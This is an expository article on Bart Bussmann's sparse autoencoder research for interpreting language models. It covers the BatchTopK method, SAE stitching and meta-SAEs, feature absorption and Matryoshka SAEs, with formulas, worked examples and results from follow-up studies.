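# Bart Bussmann's work on sparse autoencoders: BatchTopK, meta-SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs

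## Sparse autoencoders and the BatchTopK method, 2023 to 2024

Bart Bussmann is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internals. In 2024 and 2025 he worked mainly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that break a language model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to understand. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning papers, lists four of his publications, all co-authored and all on SAEs. One of them introduced BatchTopK, a small change to the rule that determines which parts of an SAE are used. His later methods and a fair amount of other people's work build on it.

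### What an SAE does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Interpreting these numbers one at a time, by labelling each neuron according to the inputs that make it respond, mostly fails because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call such neurons polysemantic and give the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model encodes many more features (concepts) than it has dimensions, so it can't give each feature its own neuron and instead stores features as directions in the space of activations, nearly at right angles to one another. They add that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can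 appear even when a model has enough neurons for all its features.

If features are directions, and only a few are present on any one token, then it should be possible to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE is an attempt to do that. It has an encoder and a decoder, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = f(x)\,W_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

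Here x is the activation vector for one token. The encoder turns it into a longer list f(x) with one entry per latent, and the function σ sets most of those entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds x from the few that remain. Each latent has a decoder direction, a vector that the decoder multiplies by the latent's activation and adds to the reconstruction. The number of latents, called the dictionary size, is usually several times the length of x. The language model GPT-2 Small has activation vectors of 768 numbers, and the dictionaries in the BatchTopK paper ranged from 3,072 to 24,576 latents.

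Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction, and many SAEs add a penalty for using too many latents:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The two terms conflict. A large dictionary with no limit on the number of active latents could copy its input almost perfectly without separating anything, but a very strict limit makes the reconstruction lose much of what the model was using.

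Researchers therefore report SAE quality as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Normalised mean squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. Cross-entropy degradation measures how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. It is useful alongside mean squared error because some errors harm the model's predictions much more than others of the same size.

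None of the three measures whether a person can understand the latents. Bussmann wrote in a comment on the page *All of Bart Bussmann's Comments + Replies* that low L0 should not be a goal in itself, and that it serves as a proxy for interpretability because the field lacks good direct measures.

Dictionary size affects which latents appear as well as how many. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one general latent in a smaller SAE. In Bussmann's example, an SAE with 768 latents had a single weekday latent, while an SAE with 49,152 latents had separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the directions for the individual days.

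### Bussmann's route into the field

Bussmann's first interpretability post, *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* (2023), examined how a much smaller network, with one hidden layer, learns to add two numbers modulo 113. The question was one of 200 open problems listed by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Bussmann found that the weights into each neuron follow cosine waves, and that the weights out of it follow a cosine of the same frequency whose phase is the sum of the two incoming phases. To check this, he built a network from random cosines without any training, and with 512 neurons it always gave the right answer.

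In 2023, Bussmann spent two months trying out independent research on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. In *My Trial Period as an Independent Alignment Researcher*, he warmly recommended the experience but also described its difficulties, including money. His next grant application had failed, and he had signed up to deliver food in the meantime. Also that year, he brainstormed a list of ways the future might go, with or without artificial general intelligence, in *60+ Possible Futures*. He meant it to help readers spell out their own probabilities and decide which futures to work towards.

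In 2024 he joined Nanda's stream in the sixth round of MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a mentorship programme, and his work there produced BatchTopK.

### From TopK to BatchTopK

Early SAEs for language models used an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of all the activations. It pushes latents to zero, but it also penalizes strong activations more than weak ones, so latents that should be active come out too small. By July 2024 there were two prominent ways to avoid this effect, which is called shrinkage.

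TopK, which OpenAI researchers had scaled up to GPT-4, drops the penalty altogether. For each token the SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is k by construction. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. An activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \text{ if } z > \theta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

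JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, but researchers can't set the average, called L0, in advance. To get a particular L0, they have to train several SAEs with different sparsity coefficients in the loss and keep the closest. TopK lets researchers set the average directly, but it uses exactly k latents for every token, even when fewer would be enough.

BatchTopK still controls sparsity directly, but it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. During training, it pools the activations of all n tokens in a batch, keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero. The average is still k per token, but whether an activation is kept now depends on the other tokens in the batch.

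For example, with k = 2 and a batch of two tokens, token A might have activations 5, 4, 3 and 0.2, and token B 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. TopK keeps the two largest for each token, which are 5 and 4 for A and 1 and 0.5 for B. BatchTopK keeps the four largest across the batch, which are 5, 4, 3 and 1, so A gets three latents and B gets one. If the decoder directions have length 1 and lie at right angles, and the full set of activations would reconstruct both tokens exactly, then the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped activations. That is 9 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 9.05 for TopK and 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.30 for BatchTopK, with the same number of active latents.

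Training otherwise follows TopK. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a small auxiliary term, with no sparsity penalty. The auxiliary term trains latents that have stopped firing to reconstruct the remaining error.

There is an obvious snag. Under the batch rule, the latents active on one token depend on which other tokens happen to share its batch. That is tolerable in training, where a batch mixes tokens from many unrelated texts. It is a poor property in a tool for examining one particular sentence. So after training, Bussmann and his co-authors replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold:

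$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{z_{i,j}(X) \mid z_{i,j}(X) > 0\}\right]$$

The threshold θ is the average, over a number of batches X, of the smallest activation that the batch rule keeps in each batch. Here z with subscripts i and j is the activation of latent j on token i. In the example above, the smallest activation kept is 1. If the smallest in the next batch were 0.8, the estimate from the two would be 0.9. Once θ is set, the SAE keeps any activation above it, so a token's latents depend only on that token.

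At this point a BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold shared by all latents. JumpReLU learns its thresholds by gradient descent along with its other parameters, while BatchTopK computes its single threshold from the data after training.

### The experiments

Bussmann and his co-authors first described BatchTopK in a short post in July 2024. They had run one sweep of training runs on one layer of GPT-2 Small and compared the method only with TopK. They warned that the improvement might be a fluke of their implementation or set-up, and said they had no plans to look into it much further.

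In that post, switching to the fixed threshold slightly improved the results, presumably because the batch rule is a noisy version of the same cut-off. Applying the batch rule to an SAE trained with ordinary TopK worked badly, as did the reverse. This means the selection rule changes what the SAE learns, so the gain doesn't come merely from picking bigger activations at the end.

The December 2024 paper, a poster at a NeurIPS workshop, added a second model and a second method for comparison. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, using 1 billion tokens of web text for each SAE. They set k to 16, 32 and 64, and chose sparsity coefficients for JumpReLU to give similar L0 values.

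BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma, in reconstruction error and in cross-entropy degradation. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures at every sparsity level on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, BatchTopK always had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it won on cross-entropy only at k = 16. At k = 32 and 64, JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions. Cross-entropy degradation is the more important measure for anyone who cares about what the model does with its activations, and Gemma is the larger and more modern model. The abstract's claim of "comparable performance" to JumpReLU seems about right.

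The paper also gives direct evidence that the number of active latents adapts to the input. Some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The distribution has a separate peak at the low end, which comes from the start-of-text token, a marker placed before every sequence. No text precedes that token, so there is little to represent. TopK with k = 32 would still use 32 latents there, while BatchTopK uses very few and leaves the rest available for other tokens.

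Bussmann and his coauthors did not test whether people can interpret the latents. They acknowledged this, and argued that BatchTopK is similar enough to TopK that its latents should be about as interpretable. That is a reasonable guess. The comparison also covers only one layer per model, and Barez and colleagues caution that few comparisons between types of SAE properly account for variation in results between random seeds.

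### Uptake

BatchTopK is now widely used, although its inventors nearly didn't pursue it. Bussmann used it in his next two projects, the meta-SAEs, which decompose the latents of another SAE, and the Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside large ones. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation for the SAELens training library, lists it among the built-in options. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests whether SAEs beat random baselines, concentrates on BatchTopK and JumpReLU because they were popular and scored best on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automated methods for labelling latents, uses a BatchTopK SAE as its main test case. All the SAEs in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use BatchTopK, with the fixed threshold at inference.

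Researchers have also applied BatchTopK to models outside language. The company Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute on Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, and Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes BatchTopK SAEs trained on the model's 26th layer. The Evo 2 paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), appeared in *Nature*. On a smaller scale, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies the method to a network that generates molecules. It lists the same advantages as the 2024 paper: the average number of active features is exactly k, the number varies from molecule to molecule, and there is no penalty coefficient to tune.

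The big public collections of SAEs use methods other than BatchTopK. Barez and colleagues note that Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, which cover Google's Gemma models, use JumpReLU, and that Llama Scope uses TopK. The two leading methods, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, may differ little in quality. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested them on synthetic data, where the true features are known, and they recovered those features almost equally well at L0 values of 20 and 25.

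*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) criticizes the selection rule itself, describing the pooled competition as an "activation lottery" in which rare latents with extreme values crowd out latents that fire moderately and often. It proposes first restricting selection to a pool of candidate latents, so that a rare latent can't be selected merely because its activation is large. The concern applies even to the toy example above, where token B lost its 0.5 activation because token A had larger ones. That loss is a fault only if the 0.5 activation was meaningful, which can't be determined from reconstruction error.

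### What happens when k is wrong

BatchTopK's main advantage over JumpReLU was that users could set L0 directly, which helps only if they know what value to choose. Researchers had usually assumed that any reasonably low L0 was as good as another.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that setting L0 too low makes an SAE learn incorrect features. Most of their experiments use BatchTopK because it gives direct control of L0, including fractional values. In the simplest one, they built artificial activations from five features, with two active on average, and made the first feature tend to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started from the correct solution, training moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a piece of the first. When they made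 the correlation negative, those latents picked up a negative piece instead.

The loss causes this, as a small example from their proof shows. The example has two features at right angles, each of strength 1, and an SAE that can use only one latent at a time. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of inputs, both features appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. A latent pointing exactly along feature 1 reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses feature 2 in the second, for an average squared error of 0.4. A latent that mixes 0.6 parts feature 1 with 0.4 parts feature 2 has an error of 0.308 on the first group but only 0.077 on the second. Its average error is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154, less than half that of the latent that points along feature 1.

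When L0 is set below its correct value, better reconstruction can mean worse latents. In a larger artificial model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for a correct SAE built by hand from the true features. Setting L0 too low affected every latent, while setting it too high also did harm but left many latents correct. Starting too high and lowering L0 to 11 during training worked, but starting too low and raising it left many latents wrong.

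Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the similarity between latents' decoder directions as an indirect sign of the right L0. The directions should be more similar if many latents share a piece of the same feature, and in the artificial models the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. For Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, similarity rises steeply once L0 drops below about 200. The SAEs also did best at sparse probing, a test of how well a handful of latents can detect a labelled concept, at an L0 of roughly 200. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 under 100.

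Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at around 200 to 250. In their 2024 experiments, Bussmann and colleagues tested the same layer at 16, 32 and 64. Their dictionary was half the size, so the figure may not carry over exactly, but all three settings look far too low. TopK and JumpReLU ran at about the same L0 values, so the comparison had no obvious bias towards BatchTopK. But BatchTopK's wins on reconstruction error come from a range of L0 where that measure is a poor guide to the quality of the latents.

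On the same layer, JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK at sparse probing once L0 went well past the best value. The authors suspect that BatchTopK's single threshold is the cause. At an L0 of 750, some of its latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, and one threshold can't correct both. In the artificial models, JumpReLU also tended to settle near the true L0 over a wide range of penalty coefficients, so its lack of direct control over L0 seems less of a drawback than it did in 2024.

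There is still no settled way to choose k in practice. The similarity measure often has a broad, flat minimum, and its inventors recommend it more for ruling out values that are clearly too low than for finding the best one. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) proposes removing k. Its SAE adds latents for each input until their combined size matches that of the input, and on GPT-2 it equalled or beat both TopK and BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say this approach seems to produce a much higher L0 than most people consider practical. Meanwhile, the values of k in use have risen. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, trains BatchTopK SAEs on models including Gemma 2 2B with k at 80 and 160.

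## Stitching and meta-SAEs: testing whether SAEs find basic units, 2024 to 2025

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its dictionary size as well as k. In 2023 there was some hope that any large enough dictionary would do, because researchers at Anthropic had conjectured that an SAE with enough latents might find a model's "true features", the concepts the model actually computes with. Bussmann spent much of 2024 testing that idea with Patrick Leask, a PhD student at Durham University. They produced two online posts and a workshop paper that year, followed by a full paper at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, with Leask and Bussmann as equal first authors.

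*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique (it has no rival versions), complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The paper tests completeness with a method called SAE stitching and atomicity with meta-SAEs. The best evidence on uniqueness came from other researchers, who trained the same SAE repeatedly from different random seeds.

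### Stitching a larger SAE into a smaller one

The extra latents in a larger SAE could represent things the smaller SAE missed, or represent the same things more sparsely. To find out which, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask (2024) trained eight SAEs with the older L1 penalty on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size each time, from 768 latents to 98,304. The SAEs' L0 stayed between 35 and 44, while squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

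Because an SAE's output is a sum of its latents' contributions, it's easy to add or remove latents after training. Stitching a larger SAE into a smaller one takes four steps:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, compute the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the smaller SAE, and keep the highest value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)
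2. If the highest value is below a threshold θ, call the latent novel. Otherwise call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Insert the novel latents into the smaller SAE.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to all the latents in the smaller SAE that it resembles more closely than θ. Then swap each linked group as a whole, taking out the old latents and putting in the new ones.

In symbols, latent i of the larger SAE is novel if

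$$\max_j \cos\left(W^{dec}_{1,i},\, W^{dec}_{0,j}\right) < \theta$$

where the subscript 1 marks the larger SAE and 0 the smaller.

For GPT-2, Bussmann and Leask set θ to 0.7. At that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE (43%) were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. When inserted separately, 628 of them reduced the smaller SAE's error. Inserting all 657 together cut it by almost 10%. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 raised the error when added individually without removing their counterparts, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

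One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the 768-latent SAE respond to words like "suggest" and "surely", and their similarity to it is 0.35 or less. When the phrase appears, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.589, about twice as much as the larger one's.

Across their whole range of SAEs, Bussmann and Leask estimated that about 35% of latents were novel. Bussmann pointed out in a comment that every latent in a smaller SAE had a close match in a larger one, but only about 65% of latents had a close match in an SAE half the size.

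This is good evidence that the smaller SAEs are incomplete. If their errors came only from having coarse or imprecise versions of the right latents, inserting latents unlike any they already have wouldn't help so reliably. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the process stops at 98,304 latents.

Swapping the reconstruction latents mostly increases sparsity. Most single swaps lowered L0 but raised the error a little, though in the ICLR paper the error also fell on average over the swapping phase. By inserting latents and then swapping, Leask and colleagues could move in small steps from the 768-latent SAE to one with 12,288.

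Bussmann and Leask also collected only the novel latents from several SAEs and retrained the decoder. The resulting "Frankenstein" SAE had 40,214 latents and reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But the comparison isn't fair, because these hybrids activate far more latents at once. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, against 44.1 for an ordinary SAE of similar size.

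The threshold is the weak part of the method. Bussmann and Leask called it somewhat arbitrary, and 281 of the reconstruction latents reduced the error when inserted, as novel latents do. The post and the workshop paper, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), used Pythia-410M as a second model. The ICLR paper used Gemma 2 2B instead, with two Gemma Scope SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. There, inserting a latent stopped helping near 0.4, so they used 0.4 as the threshold. The pattern held on both models, but "novel" doesn't mean quite the same thing in each, so the shares of novel latents aren't comparable.

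### Why larger SAEs merge concepts

Stitching also revealed the reverse of feature splitting. Some latents in the larger SAE were close to two or more latents in the smaller one, as if those had merged.

Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can cover all the combinations with six latents, and a blue square activates two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger SAE has room for nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This makes the larger SAE sparser, but its "blue square" latent carries no new information and describes less accurately how the model represents the shape.

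An SAE can reduce its L1 penalty by representing a blue square with one latent instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square". Suppose the two features are directions of length 1 at right angles, each present at strength 1. Two separate latents each have an activation of 1, so the penalty is proportional to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the merged latent whenever there is a spare place in the dictionary, even if colour and shape are statistically independent.

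The same geometry shows that the 0.7 threshold can count compositions as novel. The "blue square" latent has a similarity of 0.707 with each of its two parts, just above the threshold. A latent made of three equal parts would have a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel. Some of the 35% may therefore be compositions rather than concepts the smaller SAE lacked. The measured drop in error is better evidence of incompleteness than the count of novel latents, because adding a latent that only repeated what the smaller SAE already reconstructed would usually make the reconstruction overshoot.

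Larger dictionaries did not do steadily better on tests with known concepts, as they should if they came steadily closer to a model's basic units. Leask and colleagues measured how well the best single latent could classify text in eight datasets, such as reviews sorted by sentiment, and the best dictionary size depended on the dataset. On a test of removing one concept while leaving others intact, scores tended to fall as the dictionaries grew.

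### Breaking latents into meta-latents

If large SAEs contain merged latents, it may be possible to take them apart. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues did this in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (2024) by training a second SAE, the meta-SAE, only on the decoder directions of the first. The first was one of the GPT-2 SAEs, with 49,152 decoder directions. The meta-SAE learns to reconstruct each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents. With BatchTopK at k = 4, it uses an average of four meta-latents per direction.

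Their best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilt it from six meta-latents, listed here with their activations:

| Meta-latent | Activation |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

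A meta-SAE decomposed a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. The decompositions also gave some insight into feature splitting. In a meta-SAE trained on the decoders of all eight SAEs, a general latent for the word "talk" had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, the "talk" latent had split into several latents, most of which kept that meta-latent and added another, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for imperative verbs.

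Bussmann and colleagues described their examples as slightly cherry-picked. A latent for democratic principles decomposed into a much vaguer list of meta-latents, including "themes of personal development", and the most frequently used meta-latent had no clear meaning.

In a more systematic test in the ICLR paper, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. This shows that the decompositions are usually on topic. The test is fairly easy, though, because the four wrong answers described random latents, and Einstein is easy to recognise from "scientist" and "German" when the alternatives are unrelated.

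The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving 44.53% unexplained. Bussmann and his coauthors wrote in the 2024 post that the meta-latents did not fully account for the Einstein latent, and that the remainder might be something unique to Einstein or might also be decomposable.

Meta-latents are similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary small SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. This supports the idea that large SAEs build their latents from those of smaller SAEs. It also means there is no special reason to consider meta-latents the basic units. Meta-SAEs and small SAEs do group latents differently, however. Bussmann and colleagues linked latents that shared a meta-latent, and separately linked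 latents that resembled the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. Only about 29% of the links coincided.

### Moving Tokyo to France

A decomposition that merely makes sense to a reader is weak evidence about what a model computes, so Bussmann and colleagues tried using meta-latents to change what GPT-2 Small predicts about cities. Their large SAE has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. When they set the Tokyo latent to zero and switched on the Paris latent, the model predicted that Tokyo was in France and in Europe, that its language was French and that its currency was the euro.

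Meta-latents offered the prospect of changing these facts one at a time. The Tokyo latent breaks into four meta-latents (cities, names starting with T, Japan, and a spelling pattern), and the Paris latent into five, one of which, cities, it shares with Tokyo. The authors tried all combinations of removing Tokyo's meta-latents and adding those of Paris, rebuilding the Tokyo latent each time. Three of the successful edits removed the same meta-latents, those for cities, for T and for Japan, and differed only in what they added:

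| Meta-latent added from Paris | Facts that changed |
|---|---|
| Words in Romance languages | Language, currency |
| "-us" substrings | Country, language, currency |
| French cities and regions | Country, language, currency, continent |

The first of these is the success the authors emphasise, because Tokyo speaks French and uses the euro but stays in Japan. It stays there only narrowly, as the gap in log-probability between "Japan" and "France" shrank from 5.8 to 1.0.

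The second edit is odd because nothing about the substring "-us" should move a city to France. Bussmann and his coauthors suggest that Paris is the only major capital with that ending, but Paris doesn't end in "-us", and they admit that the explanation is unsatisfactory. A meta-latent can evidently carry information that its label leaves out.

One more edit changed the currency alone, and the remaining combinations of facts did not appear. The four that worked are also nested, since no edit changed the language without also changing the currency, or the country without also changing the language. The same pattern could arise if the edits differed mainly in how strongly they pushed Tokyo towards Paris, which would be a much less interesting kind of control. The test covered only a few pairs among three cities and didn't measure what else the edits did to the model. The ICLR paper omits the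 test, and its case against atomicity doesn't depend on it.

### Does a decomposition prove that latents aren't atomic?

One reader of the 2024 post doubted that a successful meta-SAE proves anything, because it might be possible to train a small, lossy one even on an ideal SAE if some features were so rare that dropping them would add little error. A co-author replied that the features of an ideal SAE would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to learn, but wasn't sure that such an SAE was possible or even desirable.

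A rough calculation partly supports the reply. If the decoder directions were random in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the four best matches among 2,304 other random directions would explain only about 5% of their variance. Training the meta-latents would raise that figure, but it would stay well below 55%, so the meta-SAE did find real structure. The variance explained also depends on the type of SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK SAEs but 42% for Matryoshka SAEs.

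The calculation can't establish that shared structure means composition, because basic features might not be at right angles to one another. A model could represent Monday and Tuesday as similar directions because it uses them in similar ways, without either being built from a "weekday" part. Bussmann and colleagues touch on this through two theories of concepts from philosophy, without choosing between them. On the containment theory, "Einstein" literally has "German" as a part, while on the inferential theory it only licenses the inference to "German". They also concede that a meta-SAE with as many latents as the original SAE would just learn the same latents again, so how far a latent decomposes depends partly on how small the meta-SAE's dictionary is.

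The other main objection concerned sampling. An ordinary SAE trains on tokens, so common concepts count for more, while a meta-SAE trains on decoder directions and counts each one once, however often its latent fires. The reader expected this to make meta-latents too coarse for common concepts and too fine for rare ones, and suggested sampling each direction in proportion to its average activation. An author found this plausible and added that concepts which split into many latents probably get extra weight too, but nobody had checked. The author also thought that other methods, such as rebuilding large-SAE latents from small-SAE latents by sparse regression, would give similar results. If so, the sampling problem affects which parts a latent breaks into much more than whether it breaks into parts at all.

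### Training against a meta-SAE

In a comment on a different post, Bussmann proposed turning the test into a training method. The SAE and the meta-SAE would train together as adversaries, which would push the SAE toward directions that the meta-SAE can't easily decompose. He expected this to make the SAE somewhat less sparse or its reconstructions somewhat less accurate.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, built a version of this. After every ten training steps for the main SAE, the meta-SAE gets five steps to catch up. The main SAE's loss includes the average over its latents of

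$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W^{dec}_i - \hat{W}^{dec}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

multiplied by a coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. The hat marks the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the decoder direction, so p is close to 1 for a latent that the meta-SAE rebuilds easily and close to 0 for one that it can't rebuild.

On GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5%. A language model's scores for how well descriptions of the latents fit their behaviour rose from 0.230 to 0.248. In one example, an ordinary SAE had a single latent for the word "too", while the jointly trained SAE had separate ones for "too hot" and "me too". As Bussmann had predicted, reconstruction got worse, with error rising by 9.3%.

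The gains are small. Only 51.6% of the matched latents scored better than their counterparts, and the strongest penalty gave worse correlations than no penalty. Results on Gemma 2 9B were in the same direction, but Levinson hadn't finished training those SAEs. Pushing latents apart seems to help a little, as one would expect if some of the shared structure is unwanted merging and some belongs to the model.

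### Different seeds, different latents

In 2024, uniqueness looked like the most likely of the three properties to hold. A reader of the stitching post had asked how two SAEs of the same size would compare. Leask and colleagues ran that comparison for the ICLR paper and found that 94% of the latents in one SAE had a close match in the other. SAEs of different sizes learned different latents, but repeating the same training seemed to give nearly the same result.

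Whether SAEs trained on the same data learn the same latents depends on the type of SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a small model, Pythia 160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents to maximise overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions gave the same pairing with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. (A blog version by EleutherAI, their research group, gives 53%.) For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

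Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its behaviour well, but the other SAE had no similar latent. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared many more latents with one another, which probably explains the 94%, since the GPT-2 SAEs in the ICLR paper used that penalty.

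In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 96 seeds on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if in at most 5%.

| Type of SAE | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
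| BatchTopK | 64 | 52.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% |

BatchTopK therefore depends on the seed almost exactly as much as TopK does. Both reconstruct the activations better than the L1 SAEs, but their dictionaries are less repeatable. Longer training helps, but the unstable share in the TopK SAEs levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents matter less than one might expect from their number. They fire less than half as often as stable ones, they respond more to word fragments and punctuation, and removing them does little harm to the model's predictions. Together, the unstable latents of one run span nearly the same region of activation space as those of another run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial model in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds all found the plane but used different directions within it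 as latents. This doesn't show that all the instability in real models arises this way. Where it does, the region is reproducible, but the individual latents are only one of many equally good ways to divide it up.

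## Matryoshka SAEs: keeping general features in large dictionaries, 2024 to 2026

A larger dictionary captures concepts that a smaller one misses, but it can also degrade general latents that the smaller one learned correctly. In December 2024, Bussmann and Noa Nabeshima separately published the same remedy. Each trained several dictionaries at once, one nested inside the next, so that the smaller ones had to work on their own. Both called the result a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian dolls.

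### How a general latent gets holes

Suppose an SAE has one latent for words starting with E and another for the word "elephant". Both should fire on "elephant". The SAE can use one latent there instead of two by adding the "starts with E" direction to the elephant latent's decoder direction and not firing the general latent on that word. The reconstruction is just as good, but the general latent now means "starts with E, except for elephant".

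In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption and found a clear case in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent looked like a good detector of words starting with S, but it didn't fire on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction was about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but made little difference once they had removed the "starts with S" component from that latent.

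They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not get rid of it. In artificial data with four independent features, an SAE recovered all four, but absorption appeared when they made one feature occur only alongside another. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect, say, deceptive behaviour, because the latent may fail to activate in arbitrary cases.

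### Two earlier remedies

Bussmann had tried a related remedy before absorption was named. Demian Till's post *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* argued that sparsity pushes SAEs to learn combinations of features. In a February 2024 comment on the post, Bussmann reported a "quick and dirty" test of an orthogonality penalty, which discourages decoder directions from pointing the same way. An absorbing latent shares part of its direction with the general latent, so the penalty should work against absorption too.

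He trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model and penalised the sum of the mean cosine similarity between latents, the mean of each latent's highest similarity, and the highest similarity overall. The reconstruction score fell slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 rose slightly, from about 17 to about 18, but he reported no test of whether the latents were any better. *OrtSAE* later used a penalty on high similarity to reduce absorption and composition. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) found in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization* that language models fine-tuned around an SAE with nearly orthogonal directions performed about as well as before.

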